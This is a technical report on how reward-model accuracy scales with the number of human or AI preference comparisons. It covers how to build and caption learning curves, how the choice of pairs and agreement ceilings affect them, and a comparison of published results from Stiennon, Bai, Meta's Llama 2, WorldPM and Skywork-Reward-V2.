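A compromise is to keep the learning rate constant in one main run and branch off from it. For the point at 8,000 comparisons, the team copies the model after 6,400 and lowers the learning rate over the next 1,600. Doing this for all seven sizes means processing about 77,000 comparisons, 40% fewer than separate runs would. All the points still depend on one ordering of the data, so the main run needs repeating with other shuffles. Without repeats, a smooth curve is weak evidence of precision, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history and therefore most of their random error.

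Plotting accuracy as labels arrive is the most natural method for a team mid-project, but it is the hardest to interpret because other things change as the number of labels grows. Meta did this for Llama 2, with 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Meanwhile, Meta added annotators, the existing ones gained experience, and the prompts became harder by design. Newer versions of the chat model wrote the responses, and annotators increasingly rated the two responses as nearly equal. The average comparison also became almost twice as long.

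Changes in the responses from week to week can make the curve steeper or flatter. If the test set pools pairs from every week, it includes responses unlike any the early models trained on, and later batches raise accuracy partly by covering those responses. If the team instead tests each model on the latest week's pairs, the test gets harder, and accuracy may stall even though the new data helps.

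Stiennon and colleagues' dataset changed substantially as it grew. They trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. About half of the comparisons added in the last round were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy, which the earlier rounds did not contain. The later models also had better training settings and cleaner data. A plot of these four models would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of dataset size. Their published curve instead uses models trained on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons from the dataset.

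A curve that adds comparisons in the order they were collected can show whether a project is making progress. To separate the effect of when comparisons were collected from the effect of how many there are, a team can train one model on a random sample of early comparisons and another on an equally large sample of late ones, then test both on the same pairs. Any clear difference in accuracy must come from something other than the number of comparisons.

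### What counts as one comparison

When annotators rank several responses at once, the horizontal axis needs to be defined as a count of either rankings or comparisons. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 training prompts, each with four to nine ranked responses, could therefore be plotted as 33,000 rankings or as between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

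Counting pairs overstates how much a ranking can teach the model. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight pairs of adjacent responses determine the other 28 pairs. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent two-way choices, and all of it concerns a single prompt.

On a logarithmic axis, switching from pairs to rankings shifts the curve sideways but leaves the gain per doubling unchanged, as long as the rankings have the same average length at every dataset size. The unit therefore matters little when deciding whether to double a dataset, but a great deal when comparing two projects, because counting pairs instead of rankings moves InstructGPT's data between 2.6 and 5.2 doublings to the right. The safest approach is to put pairs on the axis and give the number of prompts in the caption.

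If three annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs, the model learns from 1,000 pairs with more reliable labels, so its accuracy belongs at 1,000 on the horizontal axis. For budget decisions, it is more useful to plot accuracy against the total number of labels, since the team pays for each one. That total includes labels the team discards because they are ties or weak preferences.

Labels from AI models should be counted separately from human labels. They are usually cheap, but they reflect the judging model's biases and mistakes, so adding 90,000 of them to 10,000 human labels isn't equivalent to having 100,000 human labels. A clear way to show their effect is to plot the number of human comparisons on the horizontal axis and draw one curve with the AI labels and another without.

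### How the choice of pairs changes the curve

Two training sets of the same size can produce very different accuracies if the pairs were chosen differently. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way of choosing pairs. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and that response is paired with either the worst response or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

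Tests of the method used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the responses, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, replaced human judges. Training on 2,048 pairs, with N = 16 responses generated for each pair, gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger set required half as many responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768.

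Pukdee and colleagues explain the advantage of a large N with a simplified version of the method, in which the rejected response is a fresh random draw. Let F be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than a given response, so that F is 0.9 at the 90th percentile. The gap between the learned scores of two responses then grows in proportion to N, apart from a bounded correction. When the language model can write many different responses, each of them rare, the gap is close to

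gap = (N − 1) × log(F of the better response / F of the worse response)

For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 with N = 2 and 6.1 with N = 16. When these two responses are compared in the training data, the better one therefore wins 60% of the time with N = 2 and 99.8% of the time with N = 16. A few examples are enough to learn the preference at N = 16, because errors in the estimated scores will rarely reverse such a large gap.

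The disadvantage of choosing from 16 responses is that the best one is nearly always very good, so the data contains few comparisons between two middling responses. In a simulation with 20 seeds, a larger number of responses, N, gave higher accuracy on small datasets, but from 8,192 comparisons N = 2 did as well or better. At 131,072 comparisons, it led N = 8 by as much as 10%. On UltraFeedback, a smaller N caught up as the data grew but did not overtake a larger one.

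A learning curve for N = 16 therefore tends to start higher and climb more slowly than one for N = 2. A team that saw only the N = 16 curve might conclude that more comparisons would barely help, even though the curve is flatter partly because the team chose easy pairs.

The saving of three quarters of the comparisons would probably not carry over to human annotators. Finding the best of N responses takes N − 1 pairwise judgements, because every response except the best has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues estimate about log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. For N = 16, an annotator would need 15 judgements rather than four, so 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 judgements, almost four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. The method would also discard most of these judgements, although each is a usable comparison. A large N could still save effort where people can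 pick out the best response at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

Another reason for caution is that the same perfectly consistent judge labelled both the training and test pairs, whereas people often disagree about which response is better. The reward model was also a frozen language model with one trainable layer on top, and a fully trained model might gain more from additional pairs.

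The mix of responses also affects accuracy, even when N and the number of pairs are fixed. With 512 pairs per dataset and N = 4, Pukdee and colleagues varied the proportions of low-, middle- and high-scoring responses in the candidate pool. On safety prompts, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, while adding high-scoring ones lowered accuracy substantially. The safety test mostly requires a model to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones, and a pool of excellent responses contains few examples of that difference.

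Choosing among pairs that already exist seems to help less. Gleave and Irving trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on 4,096 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. For each comparison, the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and requested the label of the pair that looked most informative. They tried three ways of choosing that pair: how unsure a single model was, how much a group of models disagreed, and which pair a randomly chosen member of the group scored highest. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

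One explanation is that a model is often unsure about pairs that people disagree about, and a single label on such a pair is mostly noise. Disagreement within a group of models should avoid this problem, since it is meant to reflect missing knowledge rather than divided opinion. But Gleave and Irving found that it correlated only weakly with the models' actual errors (0.36 at best), probably because all the models started from the same language model and remained too similar. They also point out that writing new pairs might work better than selecting existing ones.

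Random subsets are therefore a sensible default, and they also match the pool the test set comes from. A team that wants to try another way of choosing pairs should plot its results as a second curve and test both methods on the same randomly drawn pairs.

### Checklist for the figure and caption

In the figure:

- Mark every training size on a logarithmic axis, and show the individual runs as faint dots behind the mean.
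- Start the accuracy axis at 50%, or make it obvious that it starts elsewhere, since a cropped axis makes small gains look steep.
- Draw the agreement rate and the ceiling from the same test pairs and the same kind of reference label as the model's accuracy.
- Use separate curves for different model sizes, ways of choosing pairs, and amounts of AI-labelled data.

In the caption:

- Define one comparison, and give the number of prompts, annotators and labels per pair at the largest size.
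- Explain how the team drew the subsets, whether they are nested, and how large the pool was.
- State whether the points come from separate runs, checkpoints of one run, or batches in order of collection.
- Name the starting model and any comparisons it had already learned from.
- List the settings tuned at each size, the number of learning rates and seeds tried, and the size of the development set.
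- Give the number of test comparisons and prompts, and the rule for ties and weak preferences.
- Specify whether the intervals cover seeds, shuffles, test-set error or some combination.
- Report how many pairs and votes the human band rests on, and the method used to estimate it.

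## What published curves show

Each doubling of a reward model's training data has typically raised its accuracy on comparisons from the same pool by about 1 percentage point, and by more than 4 in the steepest published case. More data has often not improved accuracy on outside benchmarks. The curves from 2020 to 2024 come from base models much weaker than today's, so their final accuracies are out of date. Their slopes are still useful because the two large studies from 2025 plot loss or benchmark scores rather than accuracy on comparisons from the training pool.

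### Summaries and dialogue, 2020–2022

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11 points, compared with 3.3 for going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000.

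A constant gain per doubling of the data means that each new comparison adds less than the one before. A thousand more comparisons add about 0.19 points to the accuracy of a model trained on 8,000, but only 0.02 points to that of one trained on 64,000. The two slopes also imply that doubling the size of the model helps about as much as tripling the data.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human. Stiennon and colleagues also published detailed results for two of their final reward models, which allow a rough check on the slope for model size. The larger model has about five times as many parameters (2.4 doublings), so by that slope it should be about 4.3 points more accurate.

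| Source of both summaries | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Difference | Labelers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3B | 65.8% | 70.8% | 5.0 points | 68.6% |
| Supervised model, 6.7B | 67.5% | 69.7% | 2.2 | 70.8% |
| Policy trained on human feedback, 6.7B | 57.4% | 62.3% | 4.9 | 60.4% |
| Supervised model, news articles | 64.8% | 66.5% | 1.7 | 66.9% |

(The main text gives 62.4% for the smaller model on news articles. The table uses the appendix figures, where 62.4% is how often labelers preferred the longer summary.) All four differences are within about one and a half standard errors of the prediction, so chance could explain why they vary.

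For dialogue, Bai and colleagues plotted curves for seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend was more regular for helpfulness alone than for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and for helpfulness they fitted a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / (8 × 10⁴))

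P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should therefore reach 72% accuracy. The gain per doubling depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state.

| What the formula predicts | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling the data | 1.0 points | 0.45 points |
| Gain from doubling the model's size | 0.5 | 0.2 |
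| Gain from 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the smallest model after one comparison | 49% | 62% |

Machine learning usually uses the natural logarithm, and the last row gives that reading some support, since a tiny model that has seen one comparison should be close to guessing. The check isn't conclusive, because it extrapolates the formula far beyond the data. Anthropic's models had also already trained on comparisons from public websites, so they could have started above 50%.

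With either base, doubling the data helps as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. By Stiennon and colleagues' slopes, however, enlarging the model helps more than adding data. Bai and colleagues' largest model was four times the size of Stiennon and colleagues', and extra parameters may help less at that scale. The projects also differed in task, annotators and training method, and the published results can't separate the effects of these differences. A team deciding between more labels and a larger model therefore needs to measure its own curves.

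Curves can differ even when the dataset is the same. When Bai and colleagues trained their models on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation comparisons, the curves were too irregular for a simple formula, and behaviour changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest that this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. The two studies also started from different models. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward models from models that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts.

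### More than a million comparisons

In 2023, Meta reported accuracy curves for the reward models used to train its Llama 2 chat models. It had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety. Larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended, which Meta took as a sign that more annotation would help. The annotators, prompts and responses all changed during the project, so the curves don't isolate the gain from doubling the number of comparisons.

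Despite all this data, the final accuracies were only 63.2% for helpfulness and 64.5% for safety. Meta's annotators had rated how much better the preferred response was, and breaking the results down by that rating explains much of the low average. The rows below show the helpfulness model's accuracy on the helpfulness test set and the safety model's accuracy on the safety test set.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
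|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

If the four groups were equally common, the averages would be 66.0% and 72.9%. The actual averages are lower, so the test sets must lean towards close pairs, especially for safety.

The mix of preference strengths can also change the shape of a curve. If 10% of the helpfulness pairs moved from the strongest group to the weakest, measured accuracy would fall by 2.6 points with no change in the model. That would cancel the gain from more than two doublings of the data at Stiennon and colleagues' rate. Meta's pairs shifted in this direction during the project.

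Annotators agree less about close pairs, but the training method may also have widened the difference in accuracy between close pairs and clearer ones. Meta changed the loss to require a larger score gap when the annotator's preference was stronger, and this improved the helpfulness model mostly on pairs that were easier to tell apart.

### Fewer than 2,000 comparisons

A reward model may learn almost nothing from its first comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with a model as the annotator. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the rest.

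In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size had a loss close to 0.69, the loss from random guessing, when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data than that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they began to improve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could be a peculiarity of their setup.

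A small dataset also means fewer updates to the model's weights, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the models needed more training steps or more comparisons. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold model's scores for the responses that the reward model selected, but training once on four times as much data improved those scores substantially.

The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one, so these labels contained no disagreement and the agreement ceiling was 100%. People's labels are noisier, which should make learning from a small dataset harder, though better base models should make it easier. In best-of-N experiments, for instance, Pukdee and colleagues found clear differences between training sets of only 512 pairs, so the 2,000 figure is not a general minimum.

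The left-hand end of a curve needs careful reading because accuracy may stay flat at first and rise later. A team that saw no improvement at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons might abandon a project just before more data started to help. A slope fitted to that flat stretch would also underestimate the gain from later doublings.

### Different datasets, different slopes

To compare datasets directly, the models and training method have to stay the same. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets:

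- HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's assistant project
- UltraFeedback, in which a language model supplied the preferences
- LMSYS, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena
- SafeRLHF, which concerns safety

The reward models were trained from four base models: one with 350 million parameters, one with about 1 billion, and two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion each.

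SafeRLHF had the steepest curve, with average gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model. LMSYS is about the same size but had a flatter curve, so size alone doesn't seem to explain the steepness, though small datasets might be expected to have steeper curves because they cover only the early doublings. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones.

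This last result seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models improved faster. The results probably differ because the models started at different levels of accuracy. All of their models began near chance, so the faster learners pulled ahead. A pretrained 7-billion-parameter model may already do well after the first few thousand comparisons, which leaves less to gain from the rest.

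Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy, which they treat as a measure of redundancy. This took only 10–25% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, depending on the model, but at least half of those in SafeRLHF. The ranking of the datasets was the same for every model.

The 95% threshold makes curves look flatter than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. If the final accuracy is 70%, the threshold is 66.5%, and accuracy can still rise by as much as 3.5 points after reaching it. A curve that gains a steady 1 point per doubling would cross the threshold with a tenth of the data and still be rising at the end.

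The same calculation gives a rough limit on the slope for HH-RLHF. Going from 10% of the data to all of it takes 3.3 doublings, and going from 25% takes two. If the final accuracy is about 70%, the average gain per doubling is at most 1.1 points starting from 10% and 1.8 points starting from 25%. Bai and colleagues' slope for their helpfulness data is within both limits, whichever logarithm they used.

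How much the two responses in a pair differ may explain part of the variation between datasets. HH-RLHF contains many pairs of very similar responses, as measured by comparing their embeddings. To test whether such pairs teach a model less, Shen and colleagues compared training on only the less similar pairs with training on a random sample of the same size. Using the less similar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. Similarity alone therefore doesn't explain why SafeRLHF's curve is steeper for the 7-billion-parameter models as well.

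### Held-out gains that don't carry over

The gains above apply to new comparisons from the same source. When Shen and colleagues tested the same reward models on RewardBench, more training data often failed to help and sometimes lowered the scores. The choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data: at every sample size they tried, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one case, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

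Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A helpful answer to a dangerous request is often harmful, so a model that has learned to reward only helpfulness will prefer the wrong response. Adding more helpfulness comparisons could strengthen that preference. Models trained on both kinds of comparison learned both preferences, and larger models were less affected by an uneven mixture.

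A single model's accuracy also varies widely between tests. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on Anthropic's, 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0% on Reddit preferences. Its training data included public datasets, some from the same sources as these tests. The 17-point range is larger than the total gain from added data in any held-out curve described so far for human comparisons of helpfulness or summaries.

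Bai and colleagues' largest model had a similar range of accuracy, scoring about 72% on held-out helpfulness comparisons and 86% on a second set of examples, which Anthropic's researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another project measured an average human score of 75% on that second set.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on internet forums instead. They treated whichever of two answers to the same question had more net votes as preferred. This gave about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on 12 outside test sets.

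The results differed sharply by type of test:

| Type of test | Example | What happened as forum data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a factual error or an off-topic answer | Loss fell at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem | Loss fell on all tests for the 72B model, on some for the 7B model and on none for the 1.5B model |
| Subjective | Predicting which response people or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size |

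Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. On some of the harder objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose.

The subjective tests are the closest to the comparisons that a reward model normally learns from. The three sets contained votes from Chatbot Arena, trained annotators' judgements from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's preferences. When tested directly on these sets, the models stopped improving after about 3 million pairs, although their accuracy at predicting votes on held-out forum pairs continued to rise. A held-out curve from the forum data alone would not have shown that the extra pairs weren't helping with these other preferences.

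Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same while accuracy on the second rose steadily, as the model learned to rely less on length. If the people or models judging a subjective test favour long answers regardless of quality, this change would lower the model's score on that test.

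To test the idea, they added four style features to the model's predictions: length, lists, headings and bold text. They chose the weights that best fitted each test set, so that differences in style would no longer hurt the model's results. This changed the results substantially for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the 72-billion-parameter model now outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena. It did not produce a downward trend as training data grew. It made little difference for HelpSteer2, so style is unlikely to explain the flat curve there.

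The more likely explanation for the higher loss is that forum voters and the other judges want partly different things. Overconfidence could also have raised the loss without affecting accuracy, but the curves still did not improve when the style analysis rescaled the scores to fit each test set. Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

The source of the pairs mattered more than their number. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange reached 62.8% accuracy on the Chatbot Arena test, compared with 60.2% for the same number of pairs from Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 62.9%. At Stiennon and colleagues' rate, gaining the 7.7 points that separate Reddit from StackExchange would take seven doublings of the number of pairs, although that rate applies to a different task and test.

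Forum training helped when the models later learned from ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on the Chatbot Arena test, adjusted for style, after further training on one of three datasets.

| Preference data | Approximate comparisons | 7B alone | 7B after forum training | 72B alone | 72B after forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
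| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did as well with 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 as with 100,000 from UltraFeedback. Going from 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons, almost seven doublings, added only 2.9 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. The datasets differ in quality and subject, so the rows aren't points on one curve. Forum training added 0.6 to 1.9 points and helped least with the largest dataset.

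Extrapolating from these curves can be unreliable. After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier part of the curve. Wang and colleagues call this a moment of epiphany, in which the model learned a more general way to represent preferences. It happened in a single run, so it could also have been an accident of training.

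### Tens of millions of curated pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also used tens of millions of pairs, but put much of its effort into choosing which ones to keep. It collected 40 million pairs from public sources and trained its main models on 26 million of them. People checked a small share of the labels, and models checked the rest.

The team compared checked and unchecked pairs using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. Adding checked pairs kept raising the average benchmark score, which rose further when the team also added the pairs that had failed the checks, with their labels reversed. The discarded pairs had therefore contained useful information but had the wrong labels.

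Smaller experiments compared ways of checking the pairs. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models similar examples with human-checked labels improved their results by 0.9 points, a smaller gain than human curation produced, but the method was cheaper.

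The quality of the human checking made a large difference too. The team gave the same annotators different amounts of help:

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

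Each condition used a different set of pairs so that annotators couldn't rely on remembering earlier answers. Before any checking, models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain, 0.4 points, is therefore too small to be evidence of an improvement, but the last gain is much larger than these differences.

These results help explain why the number of pairs in a dataset poorly predicts how well a model trained on it will perform. The final 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The team's previous model of the same size, trained on about 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1%. Going from 80,000 pairs to 26 million is 8.3 doublings, so the average rose by 2.0 points per doubling. But this calculation attributes all of the improvement to the number of pairs, and the new pairs had also passed much stricter checks.

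The base model also had a large effect. A model of about the same size built on Qwen3 and trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged 79.3%, 6.5 points lower than the Llama version.

The scores on human preferences are harder to reconcile with the flat curves from forum data. On the part of the PPE benchmark that uses Chatbot Arena votes, the new Llama model scored 77.3%, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor. If people's choices on that test were mostly noise, no model could legitimately score so high. So the forum-trained models must have been well below the ceiling set by noise, and different data could have improved them.

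Some of the 15-point improvement may come from training pairs that closely resemble the test, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* drew on more than 40 public sources and public collections of Chatbot Arena votes exist. In an experiment on JudgeBench, Zhilin Wang had already found signs that the flagship model was adapted to that benchmark's format. Testing the model on fresh votes for new prompts would show how much of the improvement is real.

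### Which results can be compared

The table puts the main curves side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Training comparisons | Gain per doubling | Final accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 8,000–64,000 | 1.1 points | 70–71% on supervised models' summaries | 69–71% on the same kinds of pair |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | Up to about 90,000 | About 1.0, if the logarithm is natural | About 72% | About 63%, researchers with crowdworkers |
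| Meta's Llama 2, helpfulness | More than 1 million, including safety | — | 63.2% | — |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 90,000, labelled by a model | Loss only | — | 100% by design |
| Shen and colleagues, SafeRLHF | Up to about 30,000 | 2.4–4.7 | — | — |
| Wang and colleagues, forum votes | Up to 15 million | No steady fall in loss on subjective tests | 62.8% on Chatbot Arena pairs (7B, 800,000 forum pairs) | — |
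| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Llama 8B | 26 million | 2.0 between two generations of data | 85.8%, average of seven benchmarks | — |

The gains in the first two rows are the most comparable because both come from human judgements, cover similar amounts of data and use held-out pairs from the training pool. Their similarity is mild evidence that a gain of about 1 point per doubling was normal for human comparisons at that scale, provided that the natural logarithm is the right one to use.

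The final accuracies in those rows can't be ranked because the test data differ. Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences, and dialogue may be easier or harder to judge than summaries. Meta's lower figure includes pairs that annotators could barely tell apart, and the two rows from 2025 use outside benchmarks.

Only the first row has accuracy and agreement from the same labelers on the same kinds of pairs. Bai and colleagues' 63% is the agreement between two different groups on a small sample, so the gap between it and 72% does not show how far the model surpassed a typical crowdworker.

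## Interpreting the curve against the ceiling

The gap between the end of the learning curve and the agreement ceiling is the most accuracy a reward model could still gain on that test set with that kind of label. To estimate how much of that gap more comparisons would close, a team has to extrapolate the curve past its last point.

### Extrapolating the curve

The simplest forecast extends a straight line on the logarithmic axis:

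accuracy = b + g × log₂(D)

Here D is the number of training comparisons, g is the gain per doubling and b is a constant. The line eventually passes 100%, so it can only be right over a limited range. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling, C:

accuracy = C − k × D^(−a)

The constant k sets the size of the gap below the ceiling, and the exponent a sets how fast the gap closes. Each doubling of the number of labelled comparisons multiplies the gap by 2^(−a), so each doubling improves accuracy by less than the one before.

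Suppose a team measures accuracies of 67.5%, 68.6%, 69.7% and 70.8% after training on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 comparisons. These points are invented, but the gain of 1.1 points per doubling and the final accuracy match figures from Stiennon and colleagues. Their repeated labels imply a ceiling between 74.4% and 80.5% for one kind of pair. The table compares a straight line with two saturating curves, one for each end of that range. All three pass through the first and last measurements.

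| Training comparisons | Straight line | Ceiling of 80.5% (a = 0.14) | Ceiling of 74.4% (a = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 16,000 | 68.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 32,000 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| 64,000 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 128,000 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| 640,000 | 74.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.4 million | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.5% |

The saturating curves miss the middle measurements by at most 0.25 points, far less than the 1-point standard error of an accuracy measured on 2,000 pairs. But at ten times the data, the three forecasts differ by almost 2 points.

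The two ceilings also imply very different amounts of data. On the straight line, accuracy reaches 74.4% at about 620,000 comparisons and 80.5% at about 29 million. On a saturating curve, accuracy never reaches the ceiling. Closing half of the remaining gap takes about 9 times as much data if the ceiling is 74.4%, and about 140 times as much if it is 80.5%.

Doubling the number of comparisons once more would not show which curve is right. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 comparisons, the straight line predicts a gain of 1.1 points and the lower curve predicts 0.7. Detecting that difference would take more than 100,000 held-out pairs if the two reward models differ on 21% of them. A team therefore has to estimate the ceiling from repeated human labels instead of reading C off a fitted curve. It can then draw a saturating curve for each end of the estimated range and report the spread between them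 as its forecast.

Research on other kinds of model doesn't support relying on one formula for every learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, found that many curves follow a power law or an exponential, but that no universal formula exists and some models get worse with more data. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes a case where a saturating power law almost perfectly predicted how well neural networks would do with 60,000 examples from the NIST dataset of handwritten characters. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) points out that the log-linear relationship some studies report between error and training size holds only if error can eventually fall to zero, which it can't when people disagree about the labels.

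Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compared formulas for how reward models improve with more data. They trained models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger reward model as the annotator. They measured how highly the annotator model scored the response that a trained model picked from as many as 8,192 candidates, rather than pairwise accuracy. For the smallest trained model, a formula using the square root of log D explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes, and a straight line in log D explained 99.0%. A 500-fold range of data, with labels free of disagreement, was therefore barely enough to show whether that model's curve bends, although the square-root formula fit significantly better for the two larger models.

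Their formula should not be applied to accuracy. It comes from a simplified theory in which response quality follows a normal distribution. A dataset of D comparisons covers at most 2D responses, and the best of n random responses is about √(2 × log n) standard deviations above average, which keeps growing as n grows. Accuracy has a ceiling, so its curve must eventually flatten more than the formula implies.

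An easy way to check any forecast is to leave out the largest training size, predict its accuracy from the smaller sizes, and compare the prediction with the measured accuracy. If the prediction misses by more than the error bars allow, the formula may be wrong, or the training settings may suit some sizes better than others. A successful prediction supports extrapolating by another doubling or two of the training size, but not by a factor of a hundred.

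### Patterns and the tests that explain them

Most positions of the curve relative to the ceiling's range have more than one explanation, so the table pairs each with a test.

| Curve | Likely explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising below the range | The model needs more data | Predict the largest size from the smaller ones |
| Flat well below the range | The model is too small, the training labels are noisy, or the pairs are too much alike | Change one of these at a time, keeping the number of pairs fixed |
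| Flat within the range | More labels of this kind will add little measurable accuracy | Rescore the same models against majority votes |
| Above the range | Training data has leaked, the reference label doesn't match the ceiling, or the ceiling comes from other pairs | Measure accuracy and agreement again on the same fresh pairs |

Before calling a curve flat, a team should work out how large a gain its test could have missed. Suppose measured accuracy rises by 0.4 points over three doublings. With 2,000 held-out pairs and models that differ on 21% of them, the 95% interval for that gain runs from −1.6 to 2.4 points, so the true gain could be as high as 0.8 points per doubling. With 13,600 pairs, the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.2 points, which rules out gains above about 0.4 points per doubling.

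*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes a final region of the learning curve where the remaining error is irreducible. None of the real applications it studied had reached this region, although toy problems had. When a curve levels off early, a fixable cause is therefore worth looking for before attributing the plateau to the limits of the labels.

For a curve that is flat well below the ceiling, the cheapest step is to retune the learning rate at the largest size. Three experiments can then separate the remaining explanations:

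- Train a larger model on the same comparisons. If accuracy rises, the original model was too small.
- Collect extra votes on a sample of the training pairs, and train one model on the majority labels and another on the original labels. If the majority labels give better accuracy, noise was slowing the model down.
- Replace half of the training pairs with a different kind, such as responses from newer policies. If accuracy rises on the same test set, the old pairs were too much alike.

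More than one experiment may succeed. For example, a larger model can get more out of noisy labels, so its success doesn't prove that the labels were clean.

When the curve is flat within the ceiling's range, the model may be at the ceiling or still several points below it. Rescoring the finished models against majority votes requires more test labels but no retraining. If accuracy against the majority keeps rising with training size, the extra comparisons were improving the model and single votes were too noisy to show it. The log loss may also keep falling after accuracy levels off, because the model's probabilities can improve without changing which response it prefers.

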